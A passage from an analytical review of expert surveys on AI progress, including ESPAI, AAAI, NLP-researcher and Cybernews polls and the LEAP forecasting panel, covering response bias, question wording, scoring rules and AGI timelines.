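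Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is an improvement and only moderate confidence in combining differently worded questions. He argues that readers will remember a single date whatever the organisers do, and he found that papers citing the survey mostly gave only the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). He also notes that AI Impacts already merges answers from people who named years with answers from people who gave probabilities, so an objection to combining differently worded questions would also apply to that practice.

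This is a fair reply, but the two cases differ. The people who named years and the people who gave probabilities were given the same definition of HLMI, whereas the HLMI and FAOL questions may describe different things. If they do, 2073 is not a forecast of either. Otherwise, it combines two answers to the same question, and the result depends on the decision to weight them equally.

Adamczewski's simplest and probably most useful change is to report the range that contains the middle half of the individual curves, instead of drawing a random selection of them. For 2048, this range runs from a 1% to a 60% chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations, so a quarter of respondents think this almost impossible by then and another quarter think it more likely than not. For 2103, the range is 25% to 100%. Some of this width comes from the wording, since respondents answered different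 questions, and Adamczewski accepts that one could call expert opinion unstable rather than divided.

AI Impacts took the criticism well and, in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2024), recommended his report and his new code, which anyone can use to rerun the analysis with different choices.

### Who answers

Survey averages include only the people who reply. Grace and colleagues had a 15% response rate in 2023. They compare it with an analysis of 199 online surveys, which found a median response rate of 26% but an expected rate of around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. Their rate is therefore normal for a survey of this size, but the answers may still be unrepresentative.

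Non-response bias depends on the response rate and on how much the silent people differ from the rest. For any average,

bias = (1 − r) × (average among respondents − average among non-respondents)

where r is the share who respond. The formula applies directly to ESPAI's combined curve, because the curve is a plain average of probabilities. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. If everyone else would have said 40% on average, the true figure for the whole list would be 41.5%. The fall in the response rate to 10% in 2024 matters less than it seems to, since it raises the multiplier only from 0.85 to 0.90. What counts is whether the people who stay silent think differently.

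Grace's team collected public information about 369 people who responded in 2023 and 589 who did not, to see whether the two groups differed. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as people on the list overall, and researchers in Asia were 84% as likely.

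Differences in response rates affect the forecast only if the groups also have different opinions. Most of the characteristics that the team checked, including citations, had no significant link with the date for HLMI. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the sample. The clearest difference was that people who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. They made up 39% of those who answered the HLMI question and gave their region, and would have made up about 46% if they had responded at the average rate. Correcting for those seven percentage points would shift the forecast by less than one year, compared with the 17-year difference between question formats.

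People who responded may hold different opinions from those who didn't, in ways that comparing their region, sex and career wouldn't reveal. More than 80% of the people with working addresses never opened the questionnaire, and nobody knows what they would have answered. In her reply to critics on the AI Impacts blog, Katja Grace writes that the organisers could pay some people much more than $50 and see whether the extra respondents give different answers. That test would be more useful than another check of demographics.

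A higher response rate still would not reach researchers who were never on the list, such as people at the leading companies who have stopped publishing. Comparing respondents with non-respondents can't detect this problem, because both groups come from the same list. Sarma and colleagues worry that surveys of AI researchers may contain too many people who are optimistic about their field. A higher response rate wouldn't fix that either, since people who think AI has no future seldom make a career of it.

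The forecast would probably be earlier if it included the missing company researchers. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers and found that those in universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading laboratories. Sacher and colleagues found that over half of Anthropic's staff think AI could handle at least four-fifths of their present job by 2030, compared with 5% of US workers. But this compares the staff with the public, and academic AI researchers might have answered much as the staff did.

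Nobody has measured the size of this effect on ESPAI. It could change the average only slightly, because each person counts once and the leading companies employ only a fraction of the field. The larger problem may be that the survey misses what researchers at these companies have learned from working with models that nobody else has seen.

### The dispute with the critics

The most direct criticism of ESPAI comes from a University College London team that ran its own survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2024, the team wrote to 99,516 people who had written AI papers in an online preprint archive, and offered no payment. In October 2025, after an earlier report of the London results, Grace put the response rates at 15% for ESPAI and 4% for the London survey. O'Donovan and colleagues give their own rate as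 7.6%, but they and Grace are counting different things.

| Stage | ESPAI 2023 | London survey 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Opened or started the questionnaire | 3,270 (18%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished it | 2,650 (14%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Included in the results | 2,778 (15%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

The percentages for ESPAI exclude addresses that did not work, which makes them slightly higher. They were still at least twice as high as the London survey's at every stage. Grace also complained that the London team had not explained how it chose its population and had apparently discarded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. The 2026 paper addresses both points, describing in detail how the team selected names and explaining that it kept only complete answers from people who had ticked a consent box.

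O'Donovan and colleagues object mainly to the kind of question ESPAI asks. They argue that it treats researchers as if their expertise gave them special insight into the future, and that asking for probabilities hides how varied and uncertain their views are. They also note that the organisation behind ESPAI focuses on existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently disempower it. When their own survey asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only about 3% of respondents named existential risk. In ESPAI's 2023 round, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

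These results are compatible, because a researcher can think that AI has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe and still worry most about fraud or false information, which are already happening. The 3% also depends on how the London team sorted the answers, since it counted worries about controlling AI (4%) and about human disempowerment (1%) separately. Answers to the open question show how rarely catastrophe is the first thing researchers think of, which ESPAI's probabilities can't show.

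The London team's survey still has a wording problem. The team also asked whether AGI is inevitable, and 51% agreed, but it didn't define AGI, so respondents may have had quite different machines in mind.

Grace gives good evidence against the suspicion that people worried about AI are more likely to answer the survey and so raise its estimates of risk. The invitation doesn't mention risk, and 95% of those who begin the questionnaire finish it, so few people can be quitting because they object to the questions. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of AI put the median chance of extinction or something similar at 5%, the same as respondents overall, so people already worried about AI can't account for the median. But this compares respondents only with each other, so it can't show whether uninterested people who answered resemble those who ignored the invitation.

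Grace is less convincing on whether respondents who answer 5% really believe the risk is 5%. In an earlier study by Karger and colleagues, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk almost a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning. Grace replies that only one study has found this and that people with a tiny risk in mind would more naturally enter 0% or 1%. Both points are reasonable, but AI Impacts hasn't tested whether such examples would change its own respondents' answers. The objection applies less to the dates for HLMI, which mostly depend on probabilities in the middle of the range.

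The survey's critics complain mainly that AI researchers have no proven ability to predict AI, and Grace disagrees with them less than the argument suggests. She lists the inconsistency of experts' predictions first among the survey's weaknesses and recommends treating the results as rough estimates. She defends asking for predictions because governments have to bet on some view of the future anyway, and many informed guesses are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. That is a good reason to run the survey, but not to plan around the year 2047, because a different question format would have given 2040 or 2057.

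## Surveys that ask whether present methods are enough

ESPAI's dates don't show which methods researchers expect to succeed, but at least three other surveys have included questions about the methods themselves. In 2022 a team mostly at New York University surveyed specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society based in Washington, surveyed its community for a report published in March 2025. Cybernews included a question about methods in its October 2026 poll. In each survey, fewer than a quarter of respondents said plainly that existing methods would be enough, but the questions concerned different methods and goals.

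### How many researchers think scaling is enough

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked respondents to imagine all the computing power and data "that could come to exist this century". Only 17% of those who took a side agreed or weakly agreed that "scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques" would then be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP. The claim is a strong version of the "Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that general methods which exploit computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge.

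The statement is easy to reject, because anyone who thinks scaling will leave even one important problem unsolved has to disagree. In the same survey, 57% said that recent large-scale work, such as language modelling, was a significant step towards AGI. So at least roughly two-fifths of respondents must have thought that scaling was bringing AGI closer but would not solve every important problem in their field. More than 72% thought the field focused too much on scale.

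AAAI asked respondents how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI, and 76% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely", according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The question covers every approach in use, although that headline mentions only language models. The 76% presumably includes researchers who think scaling could produce AGI but probably won't, such as someone who gives it a one-in-five chance.

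The Cybernews poll had a middle option. Playtech reports that 52.4% of respondents (54 people) thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% (20) thought current methods are enough and 26.2% (27) thought they might be. Someone who thinks current methods could work but probably won't would have answered "unlikely" in AAAI's survey but might well have chosen "might be" in this one. The difference between AAAI's 76% and Cybernews's 52.4% is therefore poor evidence that researchers became more confident in existing methods.

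Some of the Cybernews answers are hard to reconcile. About 23 people said that AGI already exists, but only 20 said that current methods are enough to reach it, so at least three apparently believe AGI exists without being sure that current methods can produce it. Another 45 expected AGI within five years. These two groups make up 68 of the 103 respondents, so at least 19 people in these groups must also have said that a fundamental breakthrough is needed. Most of them presumably expect the breakthrough soon. A researcher who says that deep learning needs a new idea may therefore still predict AGI soon.

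### Whether networks need symbolic methods

The best-known candidate for what deep learning lacks is symbolic AI, an older approach in which programmers write explicit rules and logical relationships, such as "every cat is a mammal", and the computer draws conclusions from them. AAAI (2025) asked for the minimum share of symbolic techniques that human-level reasoning would require. Of those who answered, 61.8% put it at half or more, including 24.8% who put it at three-quarters or more. The other 38.2% put it at a quarter or less.

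Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, a reprint of an article from the journal *Nature*, describes the result as a call for "a heavy dose" of symbolic AI and reports that the vast majority of AAAI's respondents thought neural networks alone would not reach human-level intelligence. But the figures are weaker evidence than they seem of how much symbolic AI respondents wanted. Those who answered half or more and those who answered a quarter or less add up to 100%, so nobody gave an answer in between, and respondents probably chose from a few fixed steps. By subtraction, 37% chose half, or at any rate less than three-quarters. Some of them may have used the middle of the scale to mean "some of each". Of the rest, more people wanted a quarter or less than wanted three-quarters or more.

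The phrase "half symbolic" is also unclear. It could refer to half of the code, half of the computing time or half of the steps in solving a problem, and a system's symbolic share can differ widely depending on which is measured. For example, a chess program may spend most of its computing time running a neural network and still depend on a few pages of hand-written rules for legal moves.

The same respondents defined reasoning fairly loosely. Only 23.7% thought a process had to use a formal system and a solver (a program that works through logical constraints) to count as reasoning, and 37.4% thought it had to guarantee correct results. AAAI's chapter on reasoning took this as a sign that the field should do more to explain the successes of formal methods.

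Half of the respondents to the 2022 survey thought that explicit representations of language structure, based on linguistic theory, would be necessary to solve at least some important problems. 51% thought the same of strong built-in assumptions designed by experts. Women were much more likely than men to think linguistic structure was necessary (65% against 42%), but Michael and colleagues don't establish why.

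Researchers who doubt scaling don't always favor symbolic AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the news agency AFP in early 2025 that scaling up language models would not be enough for human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). He has also called neurosymbolic approaches, which combine networks with symbolic rules, "incompatible" with the way networks learn, according to Scientific American. Sutton told *Nature* that adding a hand-crafted symbolic part is "probably a mistake". A researcher with LeCun's opinions would probably be among AAAI's 76% but not its 61.8%, so the two results are best read separately. The first shows how many respondents thought something was missing, and the second concerns one proposal for what it might be.

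### Who answered

A panel of 24 experienced researchers produced the AAAI report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). Francesca Rossi of IBM, then AAAI's president, chose the members. AAAI's staff also ran a survey to add the opinion of the society's whole community, and 475 people responded, about a sixth as many as answered ESPAI in 2023. Of the AAAI respondents, 67% gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research laboratory. About 20% were students, and 53% were in North America.

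Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% picked reasoning, so the figures on symbolic AI come from about 260 people. Only 31%, or about 147 people, picked embodied AI (AI that acts through a physical body, such as a robot's). Alan Mackworth, who chaired the chapter on that topic, warns readers to keep this self-selection in mind. Respondents may also have chosen whether to answer the AGI questions, so the 76% may not be a share of all 475.

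Chance can't explain a majority that large. Even if only 147 people had answered, the margin of error for a random sample of that size would be about seven percentage points either way. Self-selection could have a bigger effect. If a tenth of AAAI's community answered the question, the majority would disappear only if 47% or fewer of the others shared the doubt. The people who didn't answer would have to be very different from those who did, which is possible, but nobody has evidence that they are.

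The survey is therefore evidence that doubt about scaling was common in early 2025 among researchers who take part in AAAI, most of them academics. It doesn't show that three-quarters of all AI researchers shared that doubt. It shows even less about the views of staff at the companies building the largest models, who would have been a small part of the 19% of respondents from corporate research.

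Michael and colleagues defined their target population more exactly, as people who had co-written at least two papers at the main NLP venues in the previous three years, and counted 6,323 of them. They recruited through the mailing list of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), posts on Twitter and in research laboratories' chat groups, personal emails to 568 senior authors, and flyers and stickers at a conference in Dublin. They gave $10 to charity for each response. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 met the publication rule. The published results cover only those 327, about 5% of the target group.

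People in the United States made up 58% of the survey's respondents but 35% of the ACL's members, while people in China made up 3% of respondents and 9% of members. This imbalance can affect the results because opinions differed by region. In the United States, 61% of respondents said a model trained only on text could in some real sense understand language, compared with 31% in Europe. The sample was also mostly academic, with 73% from universities and 22% from industry.

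The Cybernews poll is the most recent of the three and the weakest. Its 103 respondents had published or contributed to work on AI, but a single unreviewed preprint could qualify. About 44% of them were in Europe, 26% in Asia and 21% in North America, and they worked in fields as different as planning and AI alignment. Even if they had been a random sample, the margin of error would be nearly ten points, so the poll can't establish that more than half of researchers think a breakthrough is needed. Playtech cautions that the results don't represent a scientific consensus.

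ESPAI has a much larger sample, but the results Portfolio reports from the round published in September 2026 are about dates and risks, not methods.

### What researchers think their colleagues believe

Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess what percentage of their peers would agree with each statement. On average, respondents guessed that 47% would agree with the statement on scaling, but 17% did. This was the largest gap in the survey.

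The size of the gap depends partly on how the team measured it. Respondents chose one of five ranges (0–20%, 20–40% and so on), and the team counted each choice as the midpoint of its range. Respondents who had no idea and picked at random would average 50%. The guesses about scaling varied widely, so some of the 47% probably reflects ignorance rather than a firm belief that scaling was popular.

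Ignorance can't explain the guesses about linguistics, though. About half of the respondents thought linguistic structure or built-in expert assumptions would be necessary, so random guesses would have averaged out almost exactly right, but the actual averages were too low by 12 points or more. Researchers really did underestimate their colleagues' interest in linguistic theory. They also expected more hardware and data to be the most popular answer about the source of future advances, but the most popular answer was better formulation of problems and tasks.

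The 327 knew the field well, and 96% had attended an ACL event in the previous three years. Michael and colleagues note that researchers learn about each other's opinions from colleagues at the same institution, invited talks and social media. People at one institution often think alike, while talks and social media favor people who are already prominent or say something controversial. In spring 2022, much of the discussion was about the newest large models, and anyone hearing about them every day could easily have assumed that most colleagues expected scaling to solve everything.

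A journalist or government adviser who judges the field from the same talks and posts will probably make the same mistake, without the private conversations that might correct it. Asking a confident insider what everyone else thinks doesn't help much. Respondents who were "completely confident" in their guesses were off by an average of 20.9 points, compared with 18.5 for those who were "slightly confident", the most accurate group.

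False beliefs about what colleagues think can also change what researchers do. Michael and colleagues give the example of a young researcher who avoids a topic she thinks important because she expects reviewers to dismiss it. If enough researchers do this, fewer papers on the topic appear, and the field looks even more united.

By 2025 some of the most vocal forecasters were company heads. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AGI could come as early as 2026, and Fortune notes that such predictions help justify hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. Someone who had heard only these predictions would have been surprised that 76% of respondents to AAAI's survey thought scaling was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey can correct a mistaken impression of how many researchers expect scaling to work, but it can't show whether the minority who do are right.

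### What "current methods" meant in 2022, 2025 and 2026

It is tempting to line up the three surveys and look for a trend in confidence. But respondents were judging different technology each time.

| Survey | Methods in question | Recent examples at the time | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLP researchers, 2022 | "Established existing techniques", scaled up | GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, trained to predict text | Solving practically any important NLP problem | 17% agreed they would be enough |
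| AAAI, published 2025 | "Current AI approaches", scaled up | The first reasoning models | AGI | 76% thought success unlikely or very unlikely |
| Cybernews, 2026 | Current methods | Agents that use tools and work for long stretches | AGI, as a match for a well-trained person on a wide range of tasks | 19.4% thought them enough, 26.2% thought they might be |

The NLP researchers answered the survey about five months before ChatGPT appeared. Most of them would have taken "scaling up existing techniques" to mean training a larger network to predict more text.

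The methods were changing while AAAI's panel worked. OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 soon after the panel began. AAAI's report still refers to "so-called 'large reasoning models'" and lists research on them, beside neurosymbolic work, as a way to make existing systems reason more reliably. Respondents could reasonably have disagreed about whether these models were a current approach or the new idea that scaling lacked. "Scaling up" had also become ambiguous, because developers could now use extra computing power while a model worked on a question as well as during training. By October 2026, reasoning models and the agents built on them were ordinary products, and a respondent would almost certainly have included them in "current methods".

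A researcher might have believed in 2022 that predicting text would never be enough and that networks would also have to learn by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. She would have disagreed with the 2022 statement. In 2026 she might say that current methods are enough, because they now include this trial-and-error learning. A chart of the three surveys would make her look like a convert to scaling, even though her opinion had not changed.

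The line between neural and symbolic methods has become just as hard to draw. Scientific American counts a language model as neurosymbolic if it translates a question into Python code, has the computer run the code and puts the result into words. Many agents now do this routinely. Respondents who told AAAI that reasoning needs a large symbolic part could cite these agents as confirmation, but so could those who wanted hardly any, because the network that writes the code learned to do so from data.

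Repeating a question word for word, as AI Impacts does with its questions about dates, would not solve this problem, because "current methods" refers to something different every year. The organisers would have to name the methods. They could ask, for instance, whether a network trained first on text and then by trial and error on checkable problems would reach a stated level of ability if it had a hundred times as much computing power. Researchers who answered that question again in five years would still be judging the same methods.

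## Expert panels questioned repeatedly and scored against events

Most respondents to surveys of AI researchers answer only once, so when the combined forecast shifts, as ESPAI's did in 2023, the organisers have to check whether opinions have changed or different people have replied. A panel largely avoids this problem by questioning the same people repeatedly. Its organisers can also ask for reasons and, if some questions concern the next few years, find out who was right.

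The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to question experts repeatedly and score their forecasts against events. It plans to run the panel for at least three years. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) call it the first continuous panel survey of AI experts.

### Who sits on the panel

LEAP's organisers wanted the people governments and companies would be most likely to consult, so they looked beyond researchers who build AI. A total of 339 experts completed at least one of the first three monthly questionnaires, which the institute calls waves. They were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Of the computer scientists, 41 are professors, and the median member of that group has about 7,100 citations. They are much more prominent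 than the typical ESPAI respondent, but more than half of the panel studies the effects or regulation of AI. The organisers give each of the four groups equal weight, so "the median LEAP expert" is not a typical AI researcher.

Most names came from lists compiled by fixed rules, such as lists of the most cited authors in AI, contributors to the largest models and research staff at think tanks. Invitees could also suggest others, and the form asked for two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. This should make it harder for one circle of friends to fill the panel.

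Of the roughly 4,000 people on the expanded lists, 280 (7%) completed a questionnaire. This response rate is lower than in any round of ESPAI, but LEAP asks for several hours of work a year, while ESPAI asks for about 15 minutes. Only 3.5% of the industry group completed a questionnaire, so LEAP, like ESPAI, has difficulty reaching people who work on the newest models. Murphy and colleagues add that several members skip questions about which they have inside information, and these may be the members who know most about the answer.

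The organisers correct for uneven participation by raking, a standard technique in opinion polling. They adjust each respondent's weight until the shares for one characteristic, such as age, match those on the invitation list. They then do the same for each other characteristic, and repeat the cycle until all of them match closely. In the first wave, staff of the leading AI laboratories made up 18% of the people invited but 8% of those who answered, and raking raised their share to 16%. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many members worry about the dangers of AI, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who answered, and raking cut their share to 12%.

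Murphy and colleagues found that the weights hardly changed the headline results. This is good evidence that the surplus of effective altruists had little effect on the forecasts. It's weaker evidence about laboratory employees, because the weights count each employee who took part about twice, and nobody knows whether those who refused would have answered the same way.

Two other groups answer the same questions. The first is 60 superforecasters, most of whom finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. They were not chosen for knowledge of AI, so a gap between them and the experts could reflect a bias in one group or a lack of knowledge in the other. The second is about 1,400 members of the American public, most of whom had worked hard in the institute's earlier studies.

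### How the organisers score a forecast

A wave has five or six questions, often on a single theme. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* covers the fourth wave, which was about the idea that AI could speed up its own development until progress becomes explosive. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each questionnaire and the median superforecaster spent 90. The organisers pay experts $2,000 for a full year and also award prizes for accurate forecasts and for well-argued explanations.

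The accuracy prizes rely on proper scoring rules, which give people their best expected result when they report what they actually believe. The simplest is the Brier score. If a person gives an event the probability p, and o is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

S = (p − o)²

and lower is better. Suppose that the person really believes the probability is q. The score they should expect is then

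q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on what forecasters report, so they do best by reporting the probability they believe, setting p equal to q. A forecaster who is 70% sure can expect a score of 0.21 by reporting 70% and 0.30 by reporting 100%, where lower is better.

Many LEAP questions ask for a quantity, such as the share of working hours in which Americans will use generative AI. Panelists give three numbers, including one that they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below. A proper scoring rule for that number penalizes a guess that is too high three times as heavily, per unit of error, as one that is too low. Under this rule, panelists can again expect to score best by giving the number they believe.

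Scoring requires exact terms, which can exclude events that seem to fit the question. In May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that the suspension didn't count because the company had already released the models, so a panelist who foresaw government intervention, but not at which stage, gets no credit yet.

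Murphy and colleagues plan to test whether the people who make the most accurate short-range forecasts differ from the others in their long-range forecasts. If they do, governments could give their long-range forecasts more weight. But predicting next year's test scores may require little more than extending a trend, and people who do that well could be no better than anyone else at judging whether the trend will last until 2050.

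### Questions that the panel itself will settle

LEAP asks some questions that no public statistic will settle, such as whether AGI exists or whether AI progress was "rapid". The organisers resolve these by asking the panel at a later date, a method called intersubjective resolution. Panelists therefore predict what their colleagues will say when the evidence is available.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed adding measures of how well forecasters predict each other's answers to ordinary scoring, because forecasts about distant dangers bring feedback slowly or never. The reasoning is that someone who expects the others to look for the truth can predict them best by looking for it too. Some experimental evidence supports this. Forecasters randomly assigned to predict other forecasters' answers were as accurate as those rewarded for predicting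 the event itself, and both groups were more accurate than a third group with neither incentive.

The method fails if panelists expect their colleagues to be wrong. A researcher might be sure that a machine will meet every condition for AGI by 2035, but that most of the panel will refuse to admit it for another ten years. To score well, she has to give the later date, which reflects her expectations about the panel as much as about the technology.

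The scenario question in the first wave raises the same difficulty. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each as the best match for what had happened. On average, experts expected 28% to choose slow and 23% to choose rapid (the figure that the institute's first report misworded as a probability), which leaves 49% for moderate. A panelist who expects even less progress than the slow scenario describes still has to count it as slow, so the 28% covers a wide range of expectations.

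LEAP has used the same approach to ask what AI systems will still be unable to do. In the first wave, experts described in their own words the main cognitive limitations of AI in 2025 and the ones they thought experts would name in 2030. The organisers listed the common answers, including hallucination, in which a model gives false information that sounds plausible. In the second wave, they asked what share of the panel would agree by the end of 2030 that each was a serious limitation. These forecasts about limits can therefore be checked on a set date, although only by a vote of the panel.

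### When the panel expects AGI

In the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the experts' median forecast was an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, their median forecast for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median year of 2047.

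The 2050 date applies only if the panel agrees at some point this century. In that case, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 50%. Multiplying this by the 80% chance that the panel agrees gives a rough overall forecast of 40% by 2050.

| By the end of | Chance, if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

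On these figures, the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. This calculation is approximate because the median answers to different questions may come from different people.

LEAP's definition of AGI sets a high bar. It covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so a system that outperformed nearly all programmers and mathematicians would still fail if good judges or therapists remained better at more than a tenth of their tasks. The system is compared with professionals as they performed in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise as people get better at working with AI. It must also be on sale, which excludes models that companies keep to themselves. A footnote to the institute's summary defines AGI differently, requiring AI to exceed "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That definition requires AI to beat better performers, though it is less strict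 about how many tasks the AI may fail.

ESPAI respondents in late 2024 gave HLMI an even chance by 2042, some fifteen years before LEAP's rough equivalent, even though ESPAI's definition is harder to meet in most respects. HLMI includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, whereas LEAP allows them to cost five times as much. The economists and policy specialists on LEAP's panel probably don't explain the gap, since their forecasts differ little from those of the computer scientists. The voting rule may explain part of it, because a panel could take years to recognise AGI. The different ways of combining answers may also contribute.

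The panel's near-term forecasts in the same wave are hard to reconcile. Experts were told that the best model could complete software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success, so their median forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026 implies a doubling roughly every seven months. At that pace, models would reach eight-hour tasks in the second half of 2027, but the median expert gave an even chance of this only by 2030. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. Experts may have expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, or they may have answered the two questions without checking one against the other.

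### What happens when the same people answer again

The eighth wave was also the first to repeat an earlier question, which asked panelists to place AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician and writer Nate Silver. Higher levels on the scale stand for more important technologies. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 (the century), agriculture at level 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10.

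| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The average forecast rose in all three groups, though barely among the public. A survey repeated with new people could have found the same averages, but only a panel shows how individuals changed their forecasts. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% rose by more than that and 11% fell by more. The average therefore shifted only slightly, partly because larger individual changes nearly cancelled out.

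The comparison covers only the experts who stayed. The number completing a questionnaire fell by 23% between the first and second waves. If those who dropped out tended to expect less from AI, the remaining panel would give higher forecasts than the original one. The institute can check this by comparing the first answers of those who left and those who stayed.

LEAP members can see the published results, so some of the change in their forecasts may come from reading what others said. This influence is deliberate in the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s for questioning expert panels. An organiser collects each expert's answers in private, sends everyone an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and asks them to answer again. This continues for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing. Anonymity spares junior members from contradicting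 a famous colleague in public, and the exchange of reasons can correct simple oversights. But answers usually move closer together from round to round, and the organiser can't easily tell whether people have learned something or have only moved towards the middle of the group. LEAP doesn't ask its members to converge, so the disagreement it reports is more likely to be genuine.

Murphy and colleagues also measured how much of the spread in forecasts comes from disagreement. They fitted a curve to each expert's answers, pooled the curves and split the variance of the pool into two parts:

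total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

The first part measures how unsure each person is, and the second measures how much people disagree. Across all the questions on which panelists could express uncertainty, the first accounted for 49% of the variation and the second for 51%. On AI's share of US working hours in 2030, for example, the median forecast was 18%, and the middle half of the pooled curve ran from about 7% to 35%. Someone who consulted a single LEAP expert would therefore miss around half of the uncertainty, even if that expert reported their own uncertainty honestly.

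### How far affiliation predicts belief

LEAP's first three waves give little support to the common assumption that economists generally doubt AI and company employees generally exaggerate it. Comparing the four groups of experts two at a time on every suitable question gave 408 results, 32 of which (7.8%) were statistically significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 20. The experts disagree widely, but whether someone is an economist or a computer scientist does little to predict their views.

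This is consistent with the gap between university and company researchers that Field and colleagues found in their interviews. Only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so a difference of opinion at those five companies could easily be lost in the group's results. Groups of about 70 people are also too small to reveal modest differences reliably. Murphy and colleagues note, however, that the heads of the leading companies predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, dates that most of the panel rejected.

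In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) put questions about the US economy to five groups: economists, AI industry professionals, AI policy professionals, superforecasters and the public. The study had no separate group of academic computer scientists, so it is better suited to comparing views on AI's economic effects than views on the technology itself.

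The clearest division in LEAP is between experts and the public. In 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while the median member of the public expected 50%. Experts forecast 18% for AI's share of working hours, and the public forecast 10%. The organisers checked whether careless answers explained the gap by comparing members of the public who had forecast well in other studies with those who had forecast badly. Neither group consistently expected more progress than the other.

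Superforecasters and experts mostly agreed. Superforecasters expected slightly less progress in the first three waves, but by spring 2026 they gave earlier median dates than experts for both AGI and eight-hour software tasks. They had also moved about twice as far as experts on Silver's scale. Most of these questions differed from the earlier ones, so the results don't prove that superforecasters now expect more progress than experts overall. But it is harder to argue that experts expect rapid progress only because they are attached to their field when people chosen for their accuracy on other subjects now expect much the same.

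### Separating what AI can do from what it will change

A forecast of AI's effects depends on beliefs about both how capable the technology will become and how the world will respond. The ninth and tenth waves, which ran from May to July 2026, separated these by having panelists make forecasts under different assumptions about AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid scenario it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

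The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to cause, by 2100, a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress was slow and 10% if it was rapid. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures before one on this scale could happen.

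The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts that assume rapid progress, with machines able to match the best human workers by 2030. Under that assumption, the median expert thought advanced economies would grow by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% in the past two decades, and gave only a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more. Many panelists also doubted that new AI-discovered treatments would do much to reduce deaths from malaria, tuberculosis and HIV/AIDS in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep those deaths high. In these forecasts, the benefits depend on more than the technology, so a modest forecast for growth or health is poor evidence that an expert doubts deep learning.

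## Research interviews: the limits experts name and why they disagree

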